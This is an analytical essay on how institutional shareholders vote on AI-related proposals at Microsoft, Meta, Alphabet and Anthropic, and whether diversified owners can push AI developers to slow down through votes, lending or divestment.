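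The difference between overall and independent support is large at Meta and Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with ten votes each. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that shareholders at its May meeting cast 504 million votes for a proposal requesting a report on the data Meta uses in AI, and 4,447 million against. Holders of ten-vote shares who took part had 3,423 million votes. If they cast them all against the proposal, the other shareholders voted 504 million for and 1,024 million against, so independent support was 33%, compared with 10.2% overall.

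*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, applies the same method to Alphabet. The method is approximate because insiders also own some ordinary shares. Microsoft has no ten-vote shares, so the two measures are about the same for its December 2025 results (Microsoft, 2025). The last column shows how Norway's fund voted, according to its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management.

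| Meeting | Subject of the request | Total support | Independent support (estimate) | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Data centres in countries with human rights concerns | 27.5% | 27% | For |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Checks on human rights risks | 26.3% | 26% | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Data used in AI | 13.4% | 13% | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | 9% | Against |
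| Microsoft, December 2025 | Censorship by generative AI | 0.7% | 1% | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data used in AI | 10.2% | 33% | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data centres and climate commitments | 6.9% | 22% | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Data used in AI | 12.3% | 38% | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 29% | For |
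| Alphabet, June 2026 | Data centres and climate goals | 7.4% | 23% | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Privacy of customers' data, including government use | 6.0% | 19% | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Board committee's responsibility for AI | 3.7% | 12% | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% | Against |

Meta's most popular shareholder proposal won 27.1%, but it asked for an annual vote on executive pay and had nothing to do with AI.

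The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, filed the data proposals that won the most independent support of any AI proposals at the Meta and Alphabet meetings. Microsoft shareholders voted on a similar proposal, which asked for a yearly report on the risks that improper use of outside data posed to the company and to "public welfare", according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*. An investor who feared only copyright lawsuits could support such a report as readily as one who feared harm to the public, so we can't tell from the votes how many investors were thinking about the rest of their portfolio.

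The misinformation proposal at Alphabet had a clearer public purpose. In *Google's AI Misinformation Risk*, the US campaign group Open MIC describes the case it helped the fund manager Vancity make. They cited research finding that Google's AI-written search summaries spread false claims nearly 17% of the time, and warned of "epistemic collapse", in which people can no longer tell what is true. They also argued that false claims exposed Alphabet to lawsuits. Open MIC says boards and institutional investors often treat support above 20% as a reason to start talks.

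### Is support falling?

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). But the mix of proposals differed each year, and support for the same request at the same company barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

| Request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
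| Alphabet: data used in AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Meta: data used in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Amazon: data centres and climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |

Three unpopular proposals brought down average support in 2026. Two were at Alphabet, on water and board oversight. The third asked Amazon to set up an advisory council on AI with a focus on workers, and won almost no votes. Without these three, the average would have been 10.2%, slightly higher than in 2025.

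The AI proposal with the most support at Alphabet's 2025 meeting concerned the effects of AI-driven advertising on human rights. It won 1.78 billion votes, or 14.3%, according to the counts in TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-Elect Entire Board*. If the holders of ten-vote shares had as many votes as in 2026 and cast them all against the proposal, about 43% of the other votes supported it. A proposal on discrimination by generative AI won 0.5% at the same meeting. Investors evidently distinguish between AI proposals, so low average support doesn't mean that they reject all of them.

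### How Norway's fund decides

Norway's fund supported only four of the fourteen requests in the table. It is a broadly diversified asset owner, so it would be a likely candidate if any large investor acted like a universal owner on AI.

Norges Bank Investment Management opposed all three data proposals because it saw no significant gaps in how the companies managed or reported the risk. For the same reason, it opposed the request to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI, even though it expects boards to be accountable for AI. The votes are consistent with its policy if the fund thought Alphabet's board already had adequate oversight. Alphabet had created a separate risk committee in October 2025, which met once that year.

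The fund supports well-founded requests for information that it needs as an investor, including information about a company's wider effects on society. It opposes any proposal that appears to "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods". Under that rule, it would probably reject a proposal asking a developer to delay its next model. It might support one asking for a report on how the developer would detect and contain a model that evaded its controls.

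The fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other investors can take them into account. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the fund's support had given momentum to the privacy proposal at Alphabet. But the proposal won only about 19% of independent votes, half the share that went to the data proposal that the fund opposed.

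### How the Big Three voted

In 2025, BlackRock supported 3 of the 352 proposals it voted on worldwide that concerned climate, nature or companies' effects on people, according to *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (Morrison, 2026). Most AI proposals would fall into this group, so BlackRock can't have supported more than three of those. It also supported 89 of 455 governance proposals, a group that might include requests for board oversight of AI.

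Vanguard backed no environmental or social proposals in 2025, so it probably backed none on AI. In one set of sustainability proposals, State Street supported 6 of 73, BlackRock 2 of 67 and Vanguard none of 71, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

BlackRock opposed the 2025 proposals mainly because it thought the companies already had processes to deal with the risk or the requests were too prescriptive. Norway's fund gave similar reasons, so low fees or political pressure don't necessarily explain the Big Three's opposition. But the two investors disagreed about some companies. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the Norwegian fund supported five requests on AI, privacy or human rights at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet alone, whereas BlackRock supported three requests on all social and environmental subjects worldwide in 2025.

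BlackRock's vote visibly affects independent support. It held about 2.5% of Alphabet's votes in 2026, or roughly 355 million. If it opposed the data proposal, switching its vote would have raised independent support from 38% to 47%. The proposal would still have failed because of the founders' shares, but Alphabet's board would have seen almost half of the independent votes go against it.

BlackRock doesn't file shareholder proposals, nominate directors or coordinate its votes with other investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Global Voting Spotlight*. It can therefore vote on AI catastrophe risk only if someone else puts the issue on the ballot, which fits Gordon's expectation that index funds would mostly respond to others' proposals. Unlike Norway's fund, BlackRock also doesn't announce its votes before meetings.

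Some managers may soon leave more voting decisions to AI. Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have stopped using outside voting advisers and will rely on their own AI systems. Such systems could help a small fund apply a detailed policy to thousands of votes. But systems trained mainly on past votes and ordinary financial measures may repeat the habit of judging each company separately.

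### What the proposals were about

Ten AI proposals went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Number of proposals |
|---|---|
| Energy, climate and water | 4 |
| Data collection and privacy | 3 |
| Misinformation | 1 |
| Board oversight | 1 |
| Workers | 1 |

None of the ten proposals was about AI escaping human control, terrorists or criminals using AI to kill large numbers of people, or extinction. None of the six shareholder proposals at Microsoft in December 2025 was about these risks either. Glass Lewis found that proposals on AI's social risks since 2024 had covered subjects such as advertising, discrimination and deepfakes. Elsewhere in 2026, Walmart shareholders voted on a proposal about how AI and automation would affect jobs, and shareholders of the Southern Company, an electricity supplier, voted on one about the costs of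 data centres.

Four of the ten proposals concerned the resources that AI uses. As You Sow, a US campaign group, helped file the energy proposals at the three companies, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The filers wanted to know how the companies would meet their climate commitments while data centres used more electricity. A universal owner has reason to care about the answer, but would learn nothing from it about how the AI itself might behave.

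SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that represents investors, joined Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA in filing a proposal to make a committee of Alphabet's board responsible for overseeing AI. They stressed the growing risks of AI and its possible effects on users' human rights. The proposal could have covered catastrophe risk, because a committee responsible for AI would also be responsible for its worst dangers. It was the broadest request and won about 12% of independent votes, less than narrower proposals on data and misinformation.

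The human rights proposals come closer to addressing deadly misuse. At Alphabet, more than 40 investors backed the request for a report on whether governments could use its products for surveillance or targeting. The money an investor coalition manages can greatly overstate how many votes it has. These investors together managed $1.15 trillion, but according to Nolan they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company.

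Microsoft's two human rights proposals followed protests over the Israeli military's use of its technology, the news site GeekWire reported. Shareholders will vote again on 8 December 2026 on whether Microsoft should report how well it detects misuse of its AI and cloud services. An order of Catholic nuns leads the 56 filers, who together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). At Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, 56% of non-insider votes supported a human rights impact assessment, according to a co-filer. Norges Bank Investment Management voted for a related proposal, which asked for an outside review of Palantir's human rights checks, according to its *Vår stemmegivning*.

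These votes show that many investors will ask a technology company to answer for what customers do with its products. A similar request could cover customers who use a model to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Microsoft's shareholders will have another chance to file such a request because the company has agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, even if the SEC abolishes its rule on them (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

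### SOC's new proposals

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-linked pension funds, acknowledges on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that even the leading developers admit AI poses "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". But in the four proposals it announced on 30 November 2026, it asks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report on the returns from AI spending.

SOC points out that these companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and related costs without disclosing how much revenue their AI products earn, or would need to earn to justify the cost. A diversified owner has good reason to want these figures, since AI companies make up a large part of many index funds and a collapse in their share prices would hurt the whole portfolio.

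The reports could improve safety or reduce it. If they revealed poor returns, investors might press the companies to build fewer data centres, which could slow the development of more powerful models. But executives who had to publish a revenue target might release products sooner to meet it. SOC has separately urged pension funds to be cautious about buying Anthropic's shares.

SOC might reasonably expect a question about revenue to win more votes than one about extinction. Glass Lewis concluded from the 2026 votes that investors rarely override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Missing revenue figures are easy to point to, but a board can answer a question about loss of control by saying it already has a safety policy. A more specific proposal might do better, such as one for a yearly report on which dangerous abilities a developer had tested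 for and who outside the company had checked the results. The data proposals took the same form and won a third or more of independent votes at Meta and Alphabet.

### What votes leave out

The managers could reply that they exert much of their influence outside votes. A manager can oppose a proposal because the company has already privately promised to act. BlackRock says it held 2,300 conversations with 1,800 companies in 2025, and any of those conversations could have dealt with AI. The study of carbon emissions by Ormazabal and colleagues also gives some reason to think the Big Three can influence companies they rarely vote against.

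Some proposals succeed without a vote, because investors often withdraw a proposal once the company agrees to do what they want. They may also withdraw one because they expect to lose. In 2025 Amazon tried to keep twelve proposals off its ballot, and the filers withdrew three of them. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. By then SEC staff had stopped reviewing most requests to exclude proposals, so the shorter 2026 ballot may reflect weaker shareholder rights more than successful negotiation.

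There is much less evidence about what investors say in these meetings. BlackRock's figures work out at about 1.3 conversations per company in a year, which leaves little time for a technical subject unless it comes first on the agenda. CalSTRS, Federated Hermes and the Collective Impact Coalition say they raise largely the same subjects as the proposals: jobs, energy, human rights and how boards oversee AI. Federated Hermes also raises AI safety, but with software companies that mostly build on other developers' models.

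The SEC's 2025 guidance has made private pressure harder to see and probably weaker. Since then, investors have become more guarded in meetings with companies and vaguer about how they will vote, according to Alliance Advisors, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes. A fund manager that privately asked a developer to delay a model would have legal reasons to keep quiet, especially if it had also asked the developer's rivals. Outsiders therefore can't rule out such requests, but they have no good reason to assume any were made.

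## Can outside shareholders make an AI developer slow down?

Founders, a foundation or a parent company hold the deciding votes at most of the leading AI developers, so a proposal to slow down would fail even if every outside shareholder voted for it.

### How Meta's founder outvotes everyone else

In a dual-class structure, founders' shares carry more votes than the shares sold to the public. At Meta, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share carries ten, so Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes while owning less than 14% of the company.

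At Meta's May 2026 meeting, the holders of ten-vote shares had 3,423 million votes. Other shareholders cast about 1,528 million votes on the proposal about AI data, or 31% of the total. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of all 4,951 million votes, or about 2,476 million. If the holders of ten-vote shares had all voted against it, it would have failed even with every other vote in favor.

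If outsiders cast a fraction x of the votes and insiders all vote against a proposal, it needs 0.5/x of the outsiders' votes to pass. When x is below a half, the proposal fails even if every outsider supports it. At Meta, the outsiders could have won only if the insiders, who held ten-vote shares, had cast about 28% of their own votes with them.

### Who controls the other developers

| Developer | Who holds the deciding votes | Outside support a proposal needs if insiders oppose it |
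|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 162% |
| Google | The founders of its parent, Alphabet | About 155% |
| Microsoft | Nobody | About 50% |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, and a trust that elects most directors | More than 100% |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | No public vote |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through its parent, SpaceX | More than 100% |

Microsoft is the exception because its shares carry one vote each and no founder has a majority, so shareholders could replace the board. The most popular AI proposal at its December 2025 meeting won 27.5% of the vote. A majority would be hard to win without the Big Three, which Bebchuk and Hirst estimate cast about a quarter of the votes at large US companies. If the Big Three opposed a proposal, it would need two-thirds of everyone else's votes. Even if it passed, Microsoft's board could ignore it, because such proposals usually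 aren't binding, and shareholders would have to remove directors to force the change.

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and has no public shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair does not. Pension funds may not get a vote at OpenAI soon, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a stock-market listing "ill-advised", according to a September report (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

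Outside shareholders have little power over the main Chinese laboratories either. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate a majority of the board. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through the hedge fund he also founded, so it didn't have to sell shares to the public to get started.

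Investors have long objected to dual-class shares, but they keep buying them. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, took these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of successful companies may be better placed to demand control. Even so, an investor who refused to buy dual-class technology shares would have missed those returns.

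### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave diversified investors their first chance to vote directly at a company devoted to developing frontier AI, but it gave them very few rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
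| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

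The founders' share of the vote does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic's public benefit fund has 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic can't dilute their share of the vote by issuing more shares.

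The founders can also vote their Class A shares, which adds roughly five percentage points to their share of the vote. According to the filing, the founders' combined voting power means that buyers of Class A shares generally won't affect the outcome of any vote.

The trust is a separate source of control. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four of its five seats are filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees choose four of the company's seven directors, though one of those choices needs further approval. The founders choose the other three through their shareholding.

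Before Anthropic published these terms, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the final terms as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together. Public shareholders can neither dismantle the trust on their own nor protect it from the founders.

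### Who could order a delay

The trust controls the board, but its trustees don't decide when to train or release a model. According to the S-1, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgment on whether the company has assessed the risks well enough and whether its plans are adequate. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says the board and the trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway. Sharma asks what would happen if management, the board and the trust disagreed. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he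 had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such questions.

A pension fund that wanted a delay would therefore have to persuade the chief executive first. If that failed, it could appeal to directors it didn't elect, or to trustees who could replace those directors later.

### What public shareholders can still do

Public shareholders could decide a vote at Anthropic if the founders were deadlocked. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie unless someone abstains, so a deadlock is more likely after one founder leaves and the remaining six can divide evenly.

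The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide general matters, including the election of three directors. The trust would still choose the majority of the board, so by default it would control the board alone instead of with the founders.

Shareholders can also sue, but the stake they need depends on the complaint. To enforce the trust's terms, an investor or group needs at least 10% of the votes outside the founders' special share and the trustees' holdings. According to Sharma, they must have held that stake for a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. If Class A shares made up four-fifths of the company's value, a 10% stake would have cost about $140 billion at the close of the first day's trading. A sovereign wealth fund with $2 trillion would need to put 7% of its money into this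 one company. Two of the Big Three could eventually reach the threshold together, but nobody who first bought at the listing can qualify before November 2027.

By contrast, $2 million of shares is enough to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest, though such a case is hard to win. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A judge would probably accept the directors' decision whether they delayed a model or released it.

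### The investors who asked Anthropic to wait

Some investors raised safety concerns before they had any shares to vote. SOC Investment Group wrote to several parties that could have stopped or delayed Anthropic's listing. It asked Anthropic to wait, citing safety, according to a report headlined *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It also asked Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, two of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. On 10 November, it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

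New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office advises the city's pension funds on their investments, also asked Anthropic to pause until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. This request is closer to what a universal owner would ask for than any of the 2026 AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, because it concerns how fast the company builds its models.

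Anthropic listed on 19 November despite the requests to postpone the sale. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that some potential investors had doubted the company could keep to its timetable, though they were worried about a public backlash against AI. Postponing the sale would not necessarily have slowed the research. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could have carried on for some time without selling shares to the public.

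### Could weak shareholders make AI safer?

Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes partly to insulate themselves from pressure from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If those shareholders would mostly push for faster growth, a universal owner might be better off when none of them, itself included, has any influence.

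Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, so refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Ordinary shareholders with full voting rights could put an AI developer's board in the same position. A buyer who planned to cut safety testing could offer a high price, and a shareholder who owned nothing else would want to accept.

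Investors can put pressure on an AI developer even without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible were leaving. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of safety concerns, so investors did not overrule a decision to slow down. But they helped defeat a board that had the legal power to dismiss him, and a board that dismissed a chief executive for being reckless could meet the same resistance.

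Whether outside votes would help depends on who casts them. In the earlier example, shareholders who own only the developer would support a measure costing up to $2 billion, while diversified owners would support it even at $150 billion. If diversified owners had most of the votes and acted on that incentive, founder control would make safety measures harder to pass. But the Big Three have supported few proposals on social or environmental harm, and SOC's own latest proposals concern revenue. Giving today's fund managers a majority of votes at Meta or Anthropic would probably change little at first, and it would remove the founders' protection against takeovers and hedge funds.

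That protection is worth having only if the founders are more careful than the shareholders would be. Ann Lipton, a law professor, made a similar point about Anthropic, arguing that outsiders can only decide whether to trust its founders and trustees to weigh society's interests properly. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes Lipton alongside a former employee who doubted that Anthropic's trust had any meaningful power.

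Founder control also doesn't remove commercial pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only by selling a great deal of AI. Sharma suggests testing whether a developer could afford a 90-day delay. If Anthropic's commitments were spread evenly over ten years, 90 days of computing would cost about $20 billion, and its cash could pay for that more than six times over even if revenue stopped. Anthropic could therefore afford a short delay, but a halt of several years would need new money from investors.

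### What a controlling founder has at stake

Control and ownership affect a founder's choices differently. The size of the founder's stake cancels out, as it does for the index-fund saver, so a founder who cares only about money and owns nothing else would stop at the same cost as the company would.

Founders also care about things other than money, and these weigh more heavily as their stakes shrink. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a $2 trillion company by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the founders as a group value avoiding the disaster at $100 billion on top of their shares, because they and their families would die in it. The measure is then worth $100 million to them personally, plus 0.1% of the value of their stake. With 10% of the company, they would accept a cost to the company of up to $3 billion. If they had given away most of their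 shares and kept 2%, they would accept up to $7 billion, because they would bear less of the cost.

Ambition has the opposite effect, lowering the cost the founders would accept. Suppose they also value being first to build a more powerful AI at $20 billion, on top of any profit, and the measure lowers their chance of being first by one percentage point. That makes the measure worth $200 million less to them. With a 10% stake, they would now accept a cost to the company of only $1 billion. With a 2% stake, they would refuse the measure even if it cost the company nothing, because the protection it gives their lives and shares is worth $140 million to them, less than the $200 million they lose from the lower chance of being first.

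The founders' pledge to give away their wealth makes their motives matter more, but doesn't guarantee caution. A founder could come closer to a universal owner's position by exchanging most of their shares for a broad index fund. They would then lose money if their company harmed others, and would still have the votes to prevent the harm.

### What the share price could tell investors about a delay

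On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Public shareholders had owned the stock for less than two weeks and could not have forced the decision. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 filing had described slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together, so the company went a little further alone than the filing suggested.

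A six-week delay should affect Anthropic's share price too little to show whether investors approved. If the delay pushed back all of the company's future profits by six weeks and investors discounted them at 10% a year, its value would fall by about 1.2%, or $20 billion. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its value fell by about $260 billion between the day's peak and the close. If the price normally moved by 3% a day, an observer couldn't distinguish a 1.2% fall from ordinary daily movement.

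The announcement also came on only the seventh day of trading, so there was little evidence of what an ordinary day was like. Andrews and Farboodi averaged over many model releases to study how bonds responded to AI news, and even then their results were uncertain.

A large movement in Anthropic's share price would also be hard to interpret. The price might fall because investors expected rivals to take Anthropic's customers, or because they inferred that its engineers had found something alarming. It might rise because they thought better security would prevent an expensive theft, or because a voluntary delay made strict regulation less likely. In each case, the price would reflect what investors expected Anthropic's own shareholders to gain or lose, so a diversified owner would also need to know what happened to the rest of its portfolio.

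Anthropic's legal status raises a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company must weigh the public benefit. A lower price could make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. But investors would have no reason to pay less if they didn't expect this duty to cost them anything. A high share price might therefore mean that investors welcome caution or that they expect little of it.

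### Where the work goes when one developer slows down

If shareholders persuaded one developer to slow down, other developers would gain some of what it gave up. Customers who wanted a better model would buy one from a rival. Researchers who disliked the delay might leave and take their knowledge with them. If the developer bought fewer chips, others could buy more, and investors could move their money to a less scrupulous company.

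The work might move to another listed company, where the same shareholders could make the same request. It might also move to a private company that publishes no accounts and holds no public meetings, or to a Chinese laboratory, which they would find even harder to influence.

AI developers use this argument themselves. Anthropic's safety policy says that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. *Who Elected Anthropic* replies that this reasoning makes the company's restraint depend on competition that it helps to create. Both points can be true. Rivals do respond to a pause, but a developer that wants to continue will tend to overestimate their response.

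Displacement is complete under emissions trading, where a government fixes total emissions and issues permits for that amount. If shareholders persuade one power company to burn less coal, it needs fewer permits and sells the rest. Permits become cheaper, another company buys them, and total emissions stay at the limit. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise by the same amount.

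The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. No government has fixed the total amount of frontier AI research, so rivals don't automatically take up everything that one developer gives up. They may lack the chips, staff or money, or they may slow down too. In Gan's race between three developers, when one slows down, the other two also slow somewhat because they no longer need to go as fast to win.

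A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage whichever company emits it, whereas a month of AI research may be far more dangerous at one developer than at another. Suppose a careful developer gives up some work and rivals take up part of it. The table shows how much total danger falls for every 100 units that the careful developer removes.

| Share of the work that rivals take up | Rivals equally careful | Rivals twice as dangerous | Rivals three times as dangerous |
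|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 100% | 0 | −100 | −200 |

If one developer slows down and rivals take up half the work it gives up, the total risk stays the same when the rivals are twice as dangerous and rises when they are three times as dangerous. Shareholders should therefore press the least careful developer first, but they may have the fewest votes there.

An AI developer's caution can also spread to its rivals. A power company that cuts its emissions gives its rivals spare permits, but an AI developer that spends six weeks finding a better way to contain its models can publish the method, and its rivals can use it without giving anything up. The table leaves out this kind of benefit, which could make a measure worthwhile even if rivals took every customer the developer lost.

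### How displacement changes the owner's sum

Displacement also reduces what caution costs a diversified owner, because that owner has shares in many of the companies that gain. Let f be the fraction of the developer's loss that other companies in the portfolio recover, and m the fraction of the safety gain that displacement cancels. The owner's test changes from C < dM to

(1 − f)C < (1 − m)dM.

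In the earlier example, the measure cost the developer $50 billion and saved diversified owners an expected $150 billion. Suppose 80% of the developer's lost value goes to other listed companies and displacement cancels half of the safety gain. The measure then costs diversified owners $10 billion and saves them an expected $75 billion, so it is still worthwhile for them. Displacement would have to cancel more than 93% of the gain before the measure cost them more than it saved.

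The result is different if the business moves to companies outside the portfolio. Suppose private companies and foreign laboratories take most of it, so the owner's other holdings recover only 10% of the loss, and those competitors' weaker precautions cancel 80% of the safety gain. The measure now costs the owner $45 billion and saves only $30 billion. A pension fund could reasonably support the measure at Google if it expected customers to move to Microsoft and Anthropic, and oppose it if it expected them to move to a laboratory that no outside shareholder can influence.

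## What could diversified owners do besides voting?

Under the Wall Street Rule, an old maxim, investors who dislike how a company is run should sell its shares. A pension fund that can't outvote an AI developer's founder could sell, but that would have very little effect on the developer. The fund would probably achieve more by setting conditions on new investment or asking governments for safety rules.

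### Selling the shares

When a fund sells $1 billion of Alphabet shares, the buyer pays the fund, and Alphabet's cash does not change. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe two indirect ways the sale could still matter. The new owners might press the company to behave better, but they probably care less about its behaviour than the seller did. Or the sale might lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors require. The company would then drop projects that no longer earned that return.

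How far the cost of capital rises depends on how hard it is to persuade other investors to hold the shares. Suppose investors with a fraction φ of all the money boycott companies that make up a fraction w of the market, and put the money into other companies instead. In a simple model, the return on the boycotted shares has to rise by

γσ²(1 − ρ)wφ/(1 − φ),

where σ² is the variance of returns, ρ is the correlation between the boycotted companies and the rest, and γ measures how strongly investors dislike swings. If 2% of the money boycotts a quarter of the market, with σ = 20%, ρ = 0.93 and γ = 3, the rise is 0.43 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The two groups of shares move so closely together that other investors need almost no inducement to swap one for the other.

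Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investing in the United States changes companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of new investment. Using a trade group's more generous count of ethical investors, they found an effect of only 8 basis points, according to Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. They calculate that boycotters would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Share prices barely moved when companies joined or left the index that the largest social index fund tracks.

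A boycott would probably affect AI companies somewhat more, because they make up more of the market and their shares move less closely with the rest. If they make up a third of the market and their shares have a correlation of 0.7 with the rest, a boycott by 2% of investors raises the required return by 2.4 basis points, and one by 20% raises it by 30. On $10 billion of investment, 30 basis points would cost a developer $30 million a year.

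Some evidence points to a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a study in which companies with lower environmental, social and governance scores had higher expected returns. The difference was about 13 basis points a month, or 1.6 percentage points a year, for each standard deviation in score. The researchers attributed this mainly to the scores, but even without a boycott, investors may demand higher returns from low-scoring companies because they fear lawsuits or regulation.

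Selling is an especially poor choice for a universal owner, because the owner would give up its vote and still bear the damage to everything else it owns.

### Lending and buying new shares

When a company issues bonds or new shares, it receives the money itself, so investors can ask for something in return. They can do this even when a founder controls the shareholder vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because the founder can't make anyone lend to the company.

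AI companies used to have little need for lenders. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve found strong cash flows had limited borrowing by the largest data-centre owners until this year. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the Fed's figures for the change.

| Borrowing tied to advanced computing | 2023 | 2026 |
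|---|---|---|
| New debt | $130 billion | Over $680 billion by October |
| Share of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies | Under 6% | About 31% |

Seven large technology companies have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt, such as leases on data centres that haven't opened yet. If demand for AI disappoints, pension funds and insurers are among the lenders that could lose money.

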